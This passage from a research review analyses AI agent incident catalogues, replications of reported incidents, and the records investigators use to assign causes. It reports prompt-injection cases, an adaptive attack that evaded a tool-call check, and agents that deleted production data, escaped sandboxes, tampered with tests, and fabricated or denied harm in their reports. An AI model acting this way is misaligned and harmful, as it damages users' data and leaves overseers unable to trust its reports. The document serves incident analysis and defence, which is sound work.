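These data cannot show how many incidents involved over-permission, meaning that the agent had more access than its task required. According to the registry's web page, Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* (2026), each entry covers what the agent "could touch" and whether a safeguard held. But the tool-access field is unknown in all 487 records, and for 390 of them the sources do not report how the safeguards performed. The code for identity and privilege abuse (ASI03) is a poor substitute because it does not establish what access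 the task required.

Kumar and colleagues work for Anaconda, which sells agent security products and bought Enkrypt AI in August (Anaconda, 2026). They acknowledge this conflict of interest. They planned a correction process independent of Anaconda, but it was not yet operating when they froze the data. A security vendor benefits if agents look dangerous, but the registry separates demonstrations from realized harm, which makes it less alarming, so the conflict has not obviously distorted its main finding.

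### Root causes in the ROGUE-AI catalogue

Wang and colleagues included an event only if an agent acted through a tool and the action caused harm or achieved an attacker's goal. They left out research prototypes. They verified 244 of 253 reports first published between January 2025 and October 2026. Two others conflicted with their sources. One of these had a headline blaming an AI agent for deleting the finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error.

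Further exclusions left 199 incidents, each with one root cause. The last column gives the closest of the five common labels, which Wang and colleagues do not use.

| Root cause | When it applies | Incidents | Closest common label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted instruction | The agent followed text from an untrusted source, such as a web page or email | 82 | UI injection, or other indirect prompt injection |
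| Unchecked authority | It took a high-impact action without the confirmation, limit or narrower scope that a human process would require | 27 | Missing approval or over-permission |
| Goal overreach | It left its scope, tampered with tests or escaped a sandbox | 27 | None |
| Wrong target | It acted on the wrong database, file, recipient or amount | 25 | None |
| Untrusted component | A tool, package or rule file was malicious or changed after approval | 21 | Supply-chain compromise |
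| Instruction disregard | It broke an explicit rule from its user | 8 | None |
| Fabrication | It stated something false that someone relied on | 6 | None |
| Failure escalation | Its attempt to recover from an error caused the harm | 2 | None |
| Manipulation | A person or agent persuaded or pressured it in conversation | 1 | Sometimes jailbreak |

This catalogue's definition of unchecked authority combines missing approval with over-permission, so neither has a separate total. Another 68 incidents, about a third, have causes that don't closely match any of the five labels.

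Prompt injection is the largest category, almost entirely because of the 89 attacks that researchers demonstrated on real products, 76 of which were prompt injections. Only 2 of the 72 incidents that caused harm in the wild were prompt injections, and 62 of the 72 had no attacker. The most common causes of harm in the wild were a wrong target (23) and unchecked authority (21). The other 38 incidents came from companies' own evaluations and from threat reports about attack campaigns.

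Part of this contrast arises because researchers can demonstrate attacks more easily than accidents. A security team can write a hostile email and record how an assistant responds, but an accidental deletion usually becomes public only after someone has lost data. A catalogue made up mostly of demonstrations is therefore better evidence of which attacks are possible than of which causes do the most damage.

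### The rule for choosing one cause

Wang and colleagues assign each incident to the cause closest to the agent's decision, and they use "unchecked authority" only when no other cause fits. These rules give a low count for missing approval and over-permission, because they count any incident that also involves a hostile instruction or a wrong target under another cause.

For example, Claude Code deleted the production system of DataTalks.Club, an online community for people who work with data. It ran a single command, `terraform destroy`, which deletes the cloud resources that a project manages. Wang and colleagues classify the cause as a wrong target. But most companies would want a person to confirm the removal of an entire live system, so the incident also fits the definition of unchecked authority.

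If the rule were instead to record a missing check whenever one could have prevented the harm, the DataTalks.Club case would move to unchecked authority. If all 25 wrong-target incidents moved, unchecked authority would rise from 27 to 52 of the 199 incidents, with no change in the facts of any case. Among incidents with harm in the wild, it would rise from 21 to 44 of 72, or 61%. These increases are upper limits, since some of those agents may have had adequate checks.

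The existing rule is consistent and easy to state, but it isn't evidence that permissions matter less than model behaviour, because it puts permissions last by design.

### Agreement between coders

AI models did most of the labelling. Two models from different vendors labelled each incident independently, a third settled their disagreements, and an author made the final decision where all three differed. Wang and colleagues measured the agreement between the first two with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

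$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which the coders agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree if each coder assigned labels at random, using each label as often as they actually did. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

A second check shows why the correction matters. A model that could not see the existing labels coded the 72 incidents in the wild again. It agreed on whether there was an attacker in 66 of them (92%), and on the root cause in only 55 (76%). Yet kappa was slightly lower for the attacker, at 0.68, than for the root cause, at 0.70. Most of the incidents had no attacker, so two coders would often agree on that by luck. The published figures imply chance agreement of about 74% for the attacker and 21% for the root cause:

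$$\frac{0.917 - 0.74}{1 - 0.74} \approx 0.68 \qquad \frac{0.764 - 0.21}{1 - 0.21} \approx 0.70$$

Across the six things that the first two models labelled, kappa ranged from 0.65 for whether the agent's decision caused the harm to 0.88 for the type of adversary. An incident enters the pool of 199 only if the agent's decision is judged to have caused the harm, so the least reliable label helps determine what the catalogue contains.

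Kappa measures consistency, not accuracy. The first two models read the same summaries and followed the same rules, so they could agree on a wrong answer if a summary left out an important fact. An author also checked 30 incidents at random and agreed with the assigned root cause in all of them, but this check does not measure how often a person would have chosen the same labels independently. Kumar and colleagues have no agreement figure because their second reviewer could see the first one's labels while checking all 487 records.

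Even if all 17 incidents with disputed root causes involved prompt injection, it would account for only 19 of the 72 incidents in the wild (26%), compared with 85% of the demonstrated attacks.

### Where the jailbreaks went

Neither catalogue covers much of what people call jailbreaking. Kumar and colleagues exclude text-only jailbreaks unless they result in a concrete failure of security or safety controls, so a chatbot that only gives a user a napalm recipe would probably not qualify. A jailbroken agent that breaks into a company could qualify, but none of the eight families is specific to jailbreaks. An analyst would have to classify the incident as misuse or direct prompt injection, both of which also cover other things.

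Wang and colleagues exclude "malicious operation", in which an agent does what its malicious owner wants, on the grounds that the agent made no harmful decision. This exclusion seems to cover the best-known case of a jailbroken agent, the 2025 espionage campaign against about thirty organisations. Their reasoning is debatable in that case, since Claude had safety training against such work and the attackers had to deceive it. Because of the exclusion, the single incident listed under "manipulation" is not evidence that jailbreaks of agents are rare.

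The exclusion may also affect the finding that most harm had no attacker. Of the registry's 336 records in which a generative system acted, 81 involved realized harm, and 34 of those 81 (42%) had no attacker, compared with 62 of 72 (86%) for Wang and colleagues. The registry includes misuse by an agent's own user, which probably explains part of the gap. Wang and colleagues also count ten attack campaigns from threat reports separately from harm in the wild, and adding them would lower their figure to 62 of 82 (76%). Harm without an attacker is common in both catalogues, but whether it is the majority depends on which other incidents the researchers include.

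The ROGUE-AI catalogue similarly excludes ordinary software flaws. The flaw in mcp-remote let a hostile server run commands without any decision by a model, so it would not qualify even if someone had exploited it. The registry has a family for conventional vulnerabilities and could include it.

### User complaints and METR's list

Many failures never reach the news. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) draws instead on GitHub issues posted by users of coding tools. AI models narrowed 16,586 issues to 789 candidates, and human reviewers confirmed 547 safety failures. In one, a user told Claude to add code without changing existing code. Claude changed a configuration file anyway, the system failed to start, and Claude then wrongly reported that it had reversed the change.

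An issue could have several labels. The most common labels were breaking a user's constraint or instruction (221 issues), destructive operations (134) and bypassing access controls (100). None of these is the same as over-permission, which means that the agent's access was not adequately limited in the first place. An agent that gets out of its permitted folder, for example, has bypassed an existing limit.

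The study is good evidence that agents cause serious trouble in everyday work, but it can't show how that trouble compares with attacks, because Al Hasan and Biswas looked only for unintended harm during harmless use. They also excluded six agent frameworks whose issues mostly concerned tools and setup rather than the models. It is therefore less surprising that the most common contributing factor, in 244 of the 547 cases, was a model giving too little priority to the user's instructions. When they examined 15 cases more closely, they attributed nine to the model and six to the software around it. They call this result preliminary because public complaints rarely include a record of what happened inside the agent.

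METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is a much narrower collection of 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. An AI model scored each for overreach and deception. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) defines overreach as how far an agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope, for example by breaking out of a sandbox. Deception covers steps to avoid detection, such as lying to users or erasing evidence. Both were present in 25 of the cases.

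The list is useful for studying agents' decisions, but its selection rule makes it unsuitable for comparing those decisions with other causes. METR took 21 of the cases from Anthropic's published safety reports, 3 from an OpenAI blog post and 18 from its own evaluations. Two companies anonymously shared one or both of the remaining cases. The 18 cases from METR's evaluations were the most interesting it found in a quick review of more than 100 solutions that involved cheating. METR cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not disclose.

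### Publication bias and the missing denominator

Enkrypt AI warns that "counts track who publishes, not who gets attacked." One independent research site supplied 75 of the 336 records in which a generative system acted. Removing that site's records raises the share of remaining records with realized harm from 24% to 31%, and removing those from the ten largest sources raises it to 40%.

A catalogue can make two causes look equally common when they aren't, because some kinds of incident are made public more often than others. Suppose that in one year agents accidentally destroy data 10,000 times and attackers succeed with 100 prompt injections. If one in 200 accidents becomes public but half of the injections do, a catalogue will contain 50 of each, even though accidents were 100 times as common.

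Catalogues can also be biased in the other direction, by undercounting attacks. A company notices within minutes that its database is gone, but a theft like the one researchers demonstrated with ShadowLeak might leave no trace in the victim's records. The two prompt injections among the 72 incidents in the wild could therefore be a serious undercount. This also means that an investigator examining a deleted database can't rely on 62 in 72 as the odds that no attacker was involved.

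Even a complete list of incidents would not give a rate, which also requires a denominator, such as the number of tasks that agents performed:

$$\text{incident rate} = \frac{\text{incidents}}{\text{tasks performed}}$$

An agent with 5 incidents in 100,000 tasks would look safer in a catalogue than one with 20 incidents in 10 million tasks, but its incident rate is 25 times as high (50 per million tasks, compared with 2). Wang and colleagues list 53 incidents that involve Anthropic's products and 22 that involve Google's, and they suggest that these counts reflect the size and openness of each company's user base. The catalogue's count of incidents without an attacker rose from 13 in 2025 to 77 in the first ten months of 2026, but the increase could reflect a higher failure rate, wider use or more reporting.

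Aviation has the accident rate that agent incident catalogues lack. Basu, in *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, quotes Sean McGregor, who launched the AI Incident Database, as saying that customers trust flying far more because the government records accidents and knows the risk per mile. There is not yet a standard way to report agent failures, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026). In August 2026 a coalition of more than 120 organisations, including Nvidia and Cisco, proposed a scheme that would require participants to disclose certain incidents and preserve detailed records. Such records could fill gaps like the registry's empty field for tool access. To calculate rates, companies would also have to publish how much work their agents do.

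## Controlled replications of reported incidents

Recording the reported cause of an incident in a catalogue doesn't establish that it is correct, so Wang and colleagues ran experiments on 96 of the incidents in the ROGUE-AI catalogue. They rebuilt each incident offline, usually with a matched control (an otherwise identical copy without the reported cause), and ran current models in both.

### The report as a causal claim

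Wang and colleagues break each report down into five elements, shown here for the Replit deletion.

| Element | Replit rebuild |
|---|---|
| Task | Fix a broken search in a demo application |
| Environment | A code repository under a code freeze |
| Hazard | Tests that use the production database |
| Action | Running the tests |
| Harm | Loss of production records |

The claim is that agents cause the harm more often when the hazard is present. In the replication, the preview, test and production versions share one database, according to a README file. The tests begin by recreating a table of executives, so an agent that runs them to check its repair wipes 1,206 production records. The control has the same task and freeze, but its tests create their tables in a temporary database.

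After each session, ordinary code checks whether the records are still there. This check doesn't rely on the agent's account, because agents misreport what they did. The original Replit agent reportedly fabricated test results, according to the AI Incident Database. In the replications, Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the harm in its final message in 77 of 136 harmful sessions.

The estimated effect of the hazard, $\hat{\tau}$, is the harm rate (the share of finished sessions that end in harm) with the hazard minus the harm rate without it. In the Replit rebuild, agents wiped the production records in about half of the incident sessions and in none of the 15 control sessions:

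$$\hat{\tau} \approx 0.5 - \frac{0}{15} = 0.5$$

Models vary widely around this average. GPT-5.6-luna wiped nothing in 66 incident sessions, so its estimated effect is zero. The shared database is a sufficient explanation only for an agent inclined to run the tests during a freeze.

### Five conditions for a valid replication

A replication has to meet five conditions:

1. **Reachable hazard.** An agent can cause the harm in the incident version. A deliberately reckless script has to trigger it.
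2. **Harm needs the hazard.** Even reckless runs cause no harm in the control.
3. **Minimal difference.** The files, tools and prompts of the two versions differ only in the hazard.
4. **Natural path.** Normal work on the task leads to the hazard, without more pressure than the report describes.
5. **Fidelity to the report.** Every element comes from the report or a primary source, and neutral defaults fill the gaps.

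If the hazard is reachable, necessary and the only difference between the two sets of runs, the difference in their harm rates is an unbiased estimate of the hazard's effect in the rebuild. The rebuild tests the reported claim only if it also uses a natural path and matches the report.

The second condition also means that a near-zero harm rate in the controls is partly a result of their design. In the Replit control, an agent could run the tests any number of times without losing a live record. The low rate confirms that the task alone doesn't cause the harm, but the rate at which agents run into the hazard in the incident version is more informative.

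Some replications did not meet these conditions. Seven had no control that differed only in the hazard, so part of the measured effect may come from another change. Four added a sentence, about scoring or a deadline, that was not in the reports. Harm occurred in 27 of 59 sessions with that sentence and 27 of 57 without it, so removing it made almost no difference.

### What the 89% figure includes

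The main runs tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna and GPT-5.6-sol, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the open model DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 108 replications, usually three times in each version. The models caused harm in 18% to 33% of incident sessions and at most 1% of control sessions.

Wang and colleagues reproduced the reported harm in 96 of the 108 replications (89%), but only after repairs and reruns with other models. They counted a replication as reproduced if at least one incident session caused harm.

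| Outcome | Replications |
|---|---|
| Harm in the main runs, with a statistically significant difference from the control | 32 |
| Harm in the main runs, without a significant difference | 23 |
| Harm in the main runs, but no control to compare | 2 |
| Harm only when older or weaker models ran the same rebuild | 23 |
| Harm only in later rounds of repairs and reruns | 16 |
| No harm in any run | 12 |

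The five current models therefore repeated 57 of the 108 incidents (53%) in the main runs. For the rest, the researchers gave agents more turns, removed elements that were not in the reports, or restored details of the product, such as a chat window that loads images automatically. They kept the comparison fair by making the same changes to the controls, but repeated attempts still give the harm more chances to occur. The 89% shows that most of the reported events are possible, but it does not measure how likely a current agent is to repeat one.

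Llama-3.1-8B, an older model, was the only one to repeat some of the cases, including the Grok transfer. Wang and colleagues conclude that current models no longer make such mistakes, but they have too little data to support this. If five models cause no harm in 15 sessions, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 20%.

The 12 failures include EchoLeak, where Claude Haiku 4.5 recognised the injected request as an attack and refused it. They also include a version of the AWS outage that involved Kiro, so the rebuild doesn't help settle the dispute between Amazon and the press. Reports of destructive actions often describe the harmful command but little of the session before it, so whoever rebuilds the incident has to guess what led the agent to run it.

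### Harm rates by cause

The harm rates differ widely between causes. The table leaves out three causes with only two to four replications each.

| Root cause | Replications | Harm rate in incident sessions, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted component | 13 | 49% to 73% |
| Unchecked authority | 19 | 29% to 44% |
| Goal overreach | 9 | 21% to 45% |
| Wrong target | 10 | 17% to 21% |
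| Instruction disregard | 8 | 0% to 30% |
| Untrusted instruction | 43 | 0% to 28% |

Untrusted components did the most harm with every model, partly because some can cause harm even when the model makes no mistake. In one replication, which resembles the postmark-mcp case, a mail server secretly copies every message. GPT-5.6-luna sent mail through it in all 30 repeated sessions, and each message counted as harm. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that two such replications measure the component more than the model. In others, the model has more influence on the outcome, for example when it decides whether to run a malicious skill's installer.

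The low ROGUE-AI rates for untrusted instructions are better evidence of resistance to known attacks than to a persistent attacker. Twelve of these replications rebuild published exploits against shipped products, and they caused harm in only 2 of 180 sessions. The hostile text reached the model in 108 of the 166 sessions with logs, so the models often saw it and didn't comply. But the attackers in the main runs did not revise their text after each failure. Jin and colleagues did, and their attacks on phone agents were much more successful.

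Wang and colleagues emphasise that replications without an attacker caused more harm than prompt injection for all five models, though for DeepSeek the figures were only 29% and 28%. When all replications with an attacker are included, such as those with malicious components, attacks caused more harm than accidents for three of the five models. The result therefore supports considering causes other than prompt injection, but it doesn't establish that accidents are generally more dangerous than attacks.

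The average harm for a root cause is also a poor predictor of the harm in a new case. Differences between individual replications explained 75% of the variation in harm, compared with 18% for differences between root causes and 2% for differences between models.

### Defences and adaptive attacks

About half of the replications also ran with defences from the reports or the vendors' fixes. Some of these then tested an adaptive variant of the attack against the defence. The table pools the five models' sessions.

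| Defence | Harmful sessions | Harmful sessions with an adaptive variant |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to the model or labels on untrusted text | 26 of 198 (13%) | 6 of 15 (40%) |
| Checks on tool calls, such as allowlists and spending caps | 26 of 730 (4%) | 98 of 352 (28%) |
| Confirmation by a simulated user | 0 of 135 | Not tested |
| Data-flow tracking, which follows where data came from | 0 of 141 | 3 of 62 (5%) |

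Checks on tool calls often failed because they matched the form of an action rather than its effect. One check scanned outgoing messages for account balances, so the adaptive variant was written to put the balances in an attached spreadsheet, which the check did not examine. Data-flow tracking is harder to evade this way because the balances come from the same source in either format.

The perfect score for confirmation depends on an unusually reliable simulated user, who approved only actions that the task called for. GPT-5.6-luna completed a smaller share of tasks with confirmation (7 of 27) than without any defence (94 of 234), while the other four models completed a larger share with confirmation. The two sets of tasks were different, so these results don't isolate the effect of confirmation.

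### Hazard warnings and neutral notes

In another set of experiments, Wang and colleagues changed what the agent knew by adding a note after every tool output. They used the 7 to 11 replications that each model had repeated most reliably. In the replication of the Replit incident, the note warned that the tests drop the production database.

| Change | Harm rate, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
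| No change | 85% to 98% |
| Neutral note of the same length as the full warning | 83% to 98% |
| Note that states only the fact behind the hazard | 58% to 82% |
| User's message repeats the rule | 67% to 80% |
| Note that states the hazard and its consequence | 2.5% to 62% |

The results with the neutral note rule out the explanation that adding text, whatever it said, would have made the agents more careful. With the full warning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate of harmful sessions, at 1 in 40. The contrast between the full warning and the fact-only note suggests that agents often had the relevant information but did not work out what it meant for their next action.

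This is good evidence about why the agents erred, but it is less useful as a defence, because someone has to know about the hazard before writing the warning. An operator who knew that the tests would wipe live data could instead run them on another database.

The researchers also cut off 208 harmful sessions at the first harmful step and let the same model choose again five times under each of several edits. At least one edit substantially reduced the harm in 118 sessions, and in 62 of those, two or more edits each did. In another 42 sessions, the agent repeated the harmful step in at least four of the five tries and no edit helped, including a warning immediately before the step. Most of these 42 sessions involved Gemini 3.5 Flash or DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Limits outside the model are a more promising repair for such agents than better information.

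### What a successful defence says about the cause

If a defence prevents the harm, then the harm depended on something the defence blocks, but that may not be what went wrong first. For example, a confirmation step could stop a deletion whether it began with a hostile email, a misread file path or a shared database. Its success is evidence that the deletion needed a check, but not evidence of which of the three started it.

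Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, demonstrate the difficulty in experiments on agents that handle office work for an online shop. They restored a failed run to the moment before a chosen step, replaced one action and let the agent continue five times. In one run, the agent had failed to send a customer a complete email. Replacing the email led to success in up to five of five continuations, compared with one of five with the original action. Looking up an order nine steps earlier led to success in three of five, compared with none of five with the original action. Canale and Soulis caution that an effective intervention need not be the earliest cause.

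The study also measured how often an agent recovers by luck. When its original action was replayed at a random step, the agent went on to succeed 27.7% of the time. Without that comparison, a useless fix tested once would have a better than one in four chance of appearing to work.

Testing a narrower defence can reveal more about the cause. In a replication where an MCP tool changed after the user had approved it, harm occurred in 15 of 16 sessions when the approval was tied to the tool's name, but in none of 16 when software checked a fingerprint of the tool's description at every call. Both versions had an approval step, so the specific weakness was that the approval remained valid after the description changed.

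### Limits of the rebuilds

Reports seldom include the system prompt, the earlier conversation or the model's version, so Wang and colleagues took prompts from product documentation or wrote generic ones. Such choices can change the result. As a test, GPT-5.6-sol rebuilt 11 incidents from their records without seeing the existing versions. The overall harm rates were similar, with harm in 11 of 30 sessions for the new versions and 11 of 33 for the originals. But for 5 of the 11 incidents, the incident repeated in one version but not the other. The overall rates are therefore more reliable than the result for any single incident.

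Most of the tools were simulated, and all the agents ran in the same basic software. When the researchers ran ten destructive-action replications in real products, Codex CLI and Claude Code each caused harm in 3 of 30 sessions. All the harm came from one replication, in which the agent copies placeholders for files stored in iCloud and then deletes the originals. In the Replit replication, both products asked for permission and deleted nothing.

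Three runs per condition are also too few to judge one model on one incident. Even if a model caused harm in all three incident sessions and none of three control sessions, a one-sided exact test would give

$$p = \frac{1}{\binom{6}{3}} = 0.05$$

which just misses the threshold of *p* < 0.05, before any correction for testing many incidents. Pooling the models helps, but a pooled result may not hold for the model that a particular company uses.

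The replications often use newer models than those in the reports, so they can show more directly whether an incident could happen now than why it happened originally. The results also become outdated quickly. On 63 of the replications, the later Claude Sonnet 5.5 caused harm in 12% of incident sessions, compared with 15% to 35% for the five earlier models. Because all the agents worked from text, the experiments can't test attacks that depend on a screenshot, such as decoy icons and trigger images.

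The Hugging Face break-in was too complex to rebuild in full, so Wang and colleagues tested only whether agents with impossible tasks would start to coordinate. They gave 70 agents a configuration file in which one line listed a shared message board, and 11 of the 35 agents that lacked a needed key posted requests for it. When that line listed a read-only mirror instead, none of 70 agents posted, although the board was still running. One line of configuration was enough to start the coordination, but the experiment does not explain why agents went on to attack another company.

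A matched control also tests only the cause that someone has proposed. In the Replit case, it shows the effect of the shared database but doesn't test the effects of the agent's credentials or the missing confirmation step.

### Replay tools

Other tools start from a recording or a known command and test something narrower. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes a tool that records the inputs and outputs of each model call and tool call. A developer can then run new code for one part of a run and replay the rest from the recording. In one of the paper's six examples, a user wants to sell about $1,000 of stock, but the agent's tool sells 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000. Chronicle replays the model's original request and runs a corrected tool, which blocks the sale.

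Chronicle's tests failed on the faulty code and passed on the corrected code in all six examples. Chawla and Koul built the examples themselves and used simulated model outputs, so the results are evidence that Chronicle can test a repair to a tool, but not of how often a real model would make the same request.

According to Wang and colleagues, Squidbrake reruns the commands from 12 reported incidents against its own safety rules. This can show that a rule would have blocked a deletion, but not why the agent attempted it. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) comes closer to answering that question by letting the model choose again at one recorded step and measuring how the outcomes change.

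A replay from a saved state can differ from the original run if the saved state is incomplete. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, restored 24 saved states of a test environment in which tools failed at random 20% of the time. The restored copies always agreed with one another, but in 20 of the 24 cases they differed from the original run. The saved states left out the position in the sequence of random numbers that determined which tool calls failed. When the researchers restored that position too, every copy matched the original. Wang and colleagues don't need an exact replay because they compare harm rates over many sessions, but they also have no original run to check a rebuild against.

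## Which records let an investigator assign a cause

An investigator needs records to identify a suspected cause before testing it with a controlled rerun. These records are often incomplete after an agent incident. The software may never have saved the prompt, or the attacker may have deleted the hostile message.

### What each record can establish

The table lists the most important records. A trajectory log records step by step what an agent observed and did. A hash is a short fingerprint that software computes from a file's contents.

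| Record | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Full prompt, with the source of each part | Whether hostile text reached the model, and through which channel | Whether the model acted because of it |
| Trajectory log | Whether the text arrived before the harmful action | Why the agent chose that action |
| Tool arguments and results | Whether the agent requested the harmful effect or the tool added it | What led to the request |
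| Credentials and their scopes | What the agent was able to do at that moment | Whether the task required that access |
| Approval events | What a person saw, and how they answered | Whether they understood it |
| Component versions and hashes | Whether the installed files match a known release | Whether that release was safe |
| Model version and settings | Which model to use in a rerun | Whether it will behave the same way again |

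In the postmark-mcp case, comparing the tool arguments with the sent email would have exposed the hidden recipient and pointed to the server's code.

Records can also rule out a cause. If the complete prompts contain no text from an outside party, nobody injected an instruction through them. The prompts must include any text the agent recalled from memory, since that text may have come from a hostile document it read weeks earlier.

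Ezell and colleagues link such records to the three kinds of causal factor in their framework. Users' prompts and outside content are evidence about contextual factors, while logs of the software around the model are evidence about system factors. The model's reasoning, its outputs and the log's timestamps are evidence about both of these and about cognitive errors. Ezell and colleagues recommend that an incident report include a redacted activity log, the exact versions of the model and system, and each tool's version, capabilities and access requirements. They also recommend that developers keep the unredacted logs for investigators, along with each tool's state before, during and after the incident.

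Ezell and colleagues could not tell from the public facts about EchoLeak whether Copilot had mistaken the hostile email's text for a trusted request or had recognised it as malicious and complied anyway. The difference matters for choosing a fix, because better labelling of outside text might help in the first case but not in the second.

Logs also expire. In 2025 Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers agreements under which they normally stored nothing. If a poisoned document corrupts an agent's memory and causes harm six weeks later, the logs showing how the memory was corrupted may already have been deleted.

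Microsoft's audit log for its Copilot products covers only part of the table. It records who used the assistant and when, which resources it opened, and the versions of the agent, plugins and model. TechInformed reports that Microsoft's playbook directs investigators to other tools for the full text of prompts and responses, because the audit log does not store it.

The log also has two warning flags. `JailbreakDetected` applies to a user's message, and `XPIADetected` applies to a file or email that the assistant opened. Microsoft explains that `JailbreakDetected` indicates a prompt injection by the user, so the flag identifies a channel but does not establish that anyone broke the maker's safety rules. If a renter pasted in a landlord's letter that contained malicious instructions, the flag might appear on the renter's message. The absence of a flag is also weak evidence, because a classifier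 sets the flags, and EchoLeak's email got past Microsoft's classifier.

### Linking an action to its source

A log can contain all the relevant facts without showing how they are connected. Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, studied 64 saved actions by agents in a simulated bank. The software prompted the agents to cite by number the inputs behind each action. In one case, an agent read a bill, paid the account printed on it and cited "in-3". The log showed that the account number appeared in the bill, but only a separate table showed that "in-3" referred to the bill.

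Two language models then acted as investigators. Without the table, one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6, correctly found every earlier record that contained the relevant value. But in 26 of the 28 cases that required the table, it named the records the agent had cited when it should have answered that the evidence was insufficient. It guessed correctly in 22 of those 26, so a test that counted only correct answers would have rewarded unsupported findings. With the table, it gave a correct, supported answer in 24 of the 28 cases. A simple program that matched text and looked up the numbers made no errors with or without the table. Agent software therefore needs to save the source of each input when the agent receives it, because a plausible reconstruction made later does not prove what the source was.

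Sometimes the full text survives but nobody knows which part is hostile. *PromptLocate* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool for finding it. The tool splits the text where the meaning shifts between neighbouring words and uses a trained detector to find the pieces that contain injected instructions. It then searches the pieces that follow for material that does not fit the rest. In a page of product reviews, this could identify the planted review and the account that posted it. The method works on text already known to be contaminated, and finding a hostile passage does not prove that the model obeyed it.

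### From the log to a line of code

Developers may need a more precise cause than "a poisoned document". *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (Cai, Kim and Liu, 2026) presents Origin, a tool that helps an analyst find the name, file and line number of the function call that first brought hostile content into an application.

In one example, a user of GPT-Researcher, an open-source research assistant, complains that one of its reports contains false information. The model may have invented it, or someone may have manipulated a web page or poisoned a file in the user's knowledge base. The trajectory log lets the analyst rule out the model and the web pages, but it does not record individual function calls. The source code has 1,895 calls that could have let in untrusted content. The analyst can use the log to discard irrelevant paths through the program, but that still leaves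 1,518 calls, which would take hours to inspect by hand.

Origin shortens the search in four steps.

1. Developers label the functions that exchange data with outside sources, such as web pages, or internal ones, such as memory. In the five applications tested, 2% to 9% of functions received a label.
2. Origin traces how data flows through the program from every call, and uses the labels to sort functions by role, such as recalling stored information or assembling a prompt.
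3. The analyst asks whether data can flow from one role to another, for example from the knowledge base into a prompt. This reduced the material to between 6% and 36% of its original size.
4. The analyst chooses a start and an end point from what remains, and Origin returns the possible paths between them.

In each of eight incidents across five applications, this left only the correct candidate. Three older code analysis tools could not confirm the answer for seven of the eight incidents, even when Cai and colleagues supplied it.

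Origin is designed for applications in which ordinary code fixes the order of steps. It does not cover agents such as the open-source OpenClaw, in which the model decides what to do next, so it would probably not help with the assistant that forwarded the contract. Cai and colleagues found that it can still work if both the entry of the hostile content and the harm occur outside the part of the program where the model chooses. Origin also cannot trace an incident past the point where a framework such as LangChain determines which function runs, and it depends on the developers' labels. The case studies describe the team's own use of the tool, so they are weak evidence of how well other analysts would do with it.

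Automatic incident response can also provide records, though it can destroy them. *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) describes the Agent Incident Response framework, which checks an agent's work against written rules after each step. If the agent has copied a sensitive file into an unprotected folder, for example, the framework directs the agent to delete the copy, ends the task and has the agent write a new rule to block similar plans.

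With rules written by people, AIR detected 542 of 567 incidents caused by a coding agent (96%), all 143 caused by an agent handling objects in a simulated environment, and 44 of 47 caused by a browser agent (94%). It raised no false alarms in 85 safe tasks. When a model wrote the rules, detection fell to 85% for the coding agent and 89% for the browser agent.

AIR does not assign a root cause. Its rule about copied files applies whether the agent obeyed a hostile email or misread the user's request. The agent also judges its own work, so an attacker who has influenced the agent might influence that judgement too. The cleanup may delete evidence, so the software should save the prompt, the tool call and the affected files first.

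### Why explanations and single reruns are weak evidence

An agent's explanation of an incident may be unreliable because it comes from the same model that made the mistake, and the hostile text may still be in its prompt. In one set of tests by Yun and colleagues, an agent took an unauthorised action in four runs where hostile text was present. In all four, the agent left the hostile text out of its list of sources for that action, so an investigator relying on the list would have missed it. In two of those runs, the agent had cited the text earlier. All four runs involved the same model and the same bill-paying task, so they do not give a general rate.

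Reasoning traces, the text that a model writes before it acts, are more useful but still unreliable. Ezell and colleagues describe an OpenAI agent whose trace revealed its plan to cheat in an evaluation by skipping tests. They also cite research that found these traces do not always match the process behind a model's answer. A trace that mentions a stranger's email gives the investigator a good reason to look for that email in the prompt, but the email could still be the cause even if the trace omits it.

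A single failed rerun is also weak evidence. Suppose the hostile line in the contract case works 30% of the time. One rerun would fail 70% of the time even if the line had caused the leak. It would take nine failures in a row to bring the probability of that result below 5%:

$$0.7^8 \approx 0.058 \qquad 0.7^9 \approx 0.040$$

Setting a hosted model's temperature, which controls randomness, to zero does not guarantee the same output each time. Yun and colleagues reran one incident twice with the hostile text and twice without it. The harm did not recur in any of the four runs, so the comparison could not show whether the text had contributed to the harm.

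### Evidence for and against each cause

An investigator should know what would refute an explanation before accepting it.

| Cause | Evidence that points to it | Evidence that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Before the harmful action, the prompt contained text from someone without authority that asked for that action | The text arrived later or never reached the model, or the harm is just as common without it |
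| Jailbreak | The user's own messages led the model to break its maker's safety rules | Someone else wrote the text, or no such rule covered the action |
| Software flaw | The exploit still works when a fixed script replaces the model | The code did what it should, and the harm required a bad choice by the model |
| Hostile component | The installed files differ from the genuine source, or the publisher added hostile code or text | The files match a release that reviewers found clean, or a clean copy causes the same harm |
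| No attacker | Complete prompts and verified components contain nothing hostile, and an ordinary error explains the action | Hostile text turns up in an earlier session, or a component turns out to be altered |

More than one row of the table may apply to an incident. With MS-Agent, for example, the attacker's command would get past the faulty check even if a script sent it, which is evidence of the flaw. A hostile document in the prompt is evidence of the injection. The table omits over-permission and missing approval because they can accompany any of these causes.

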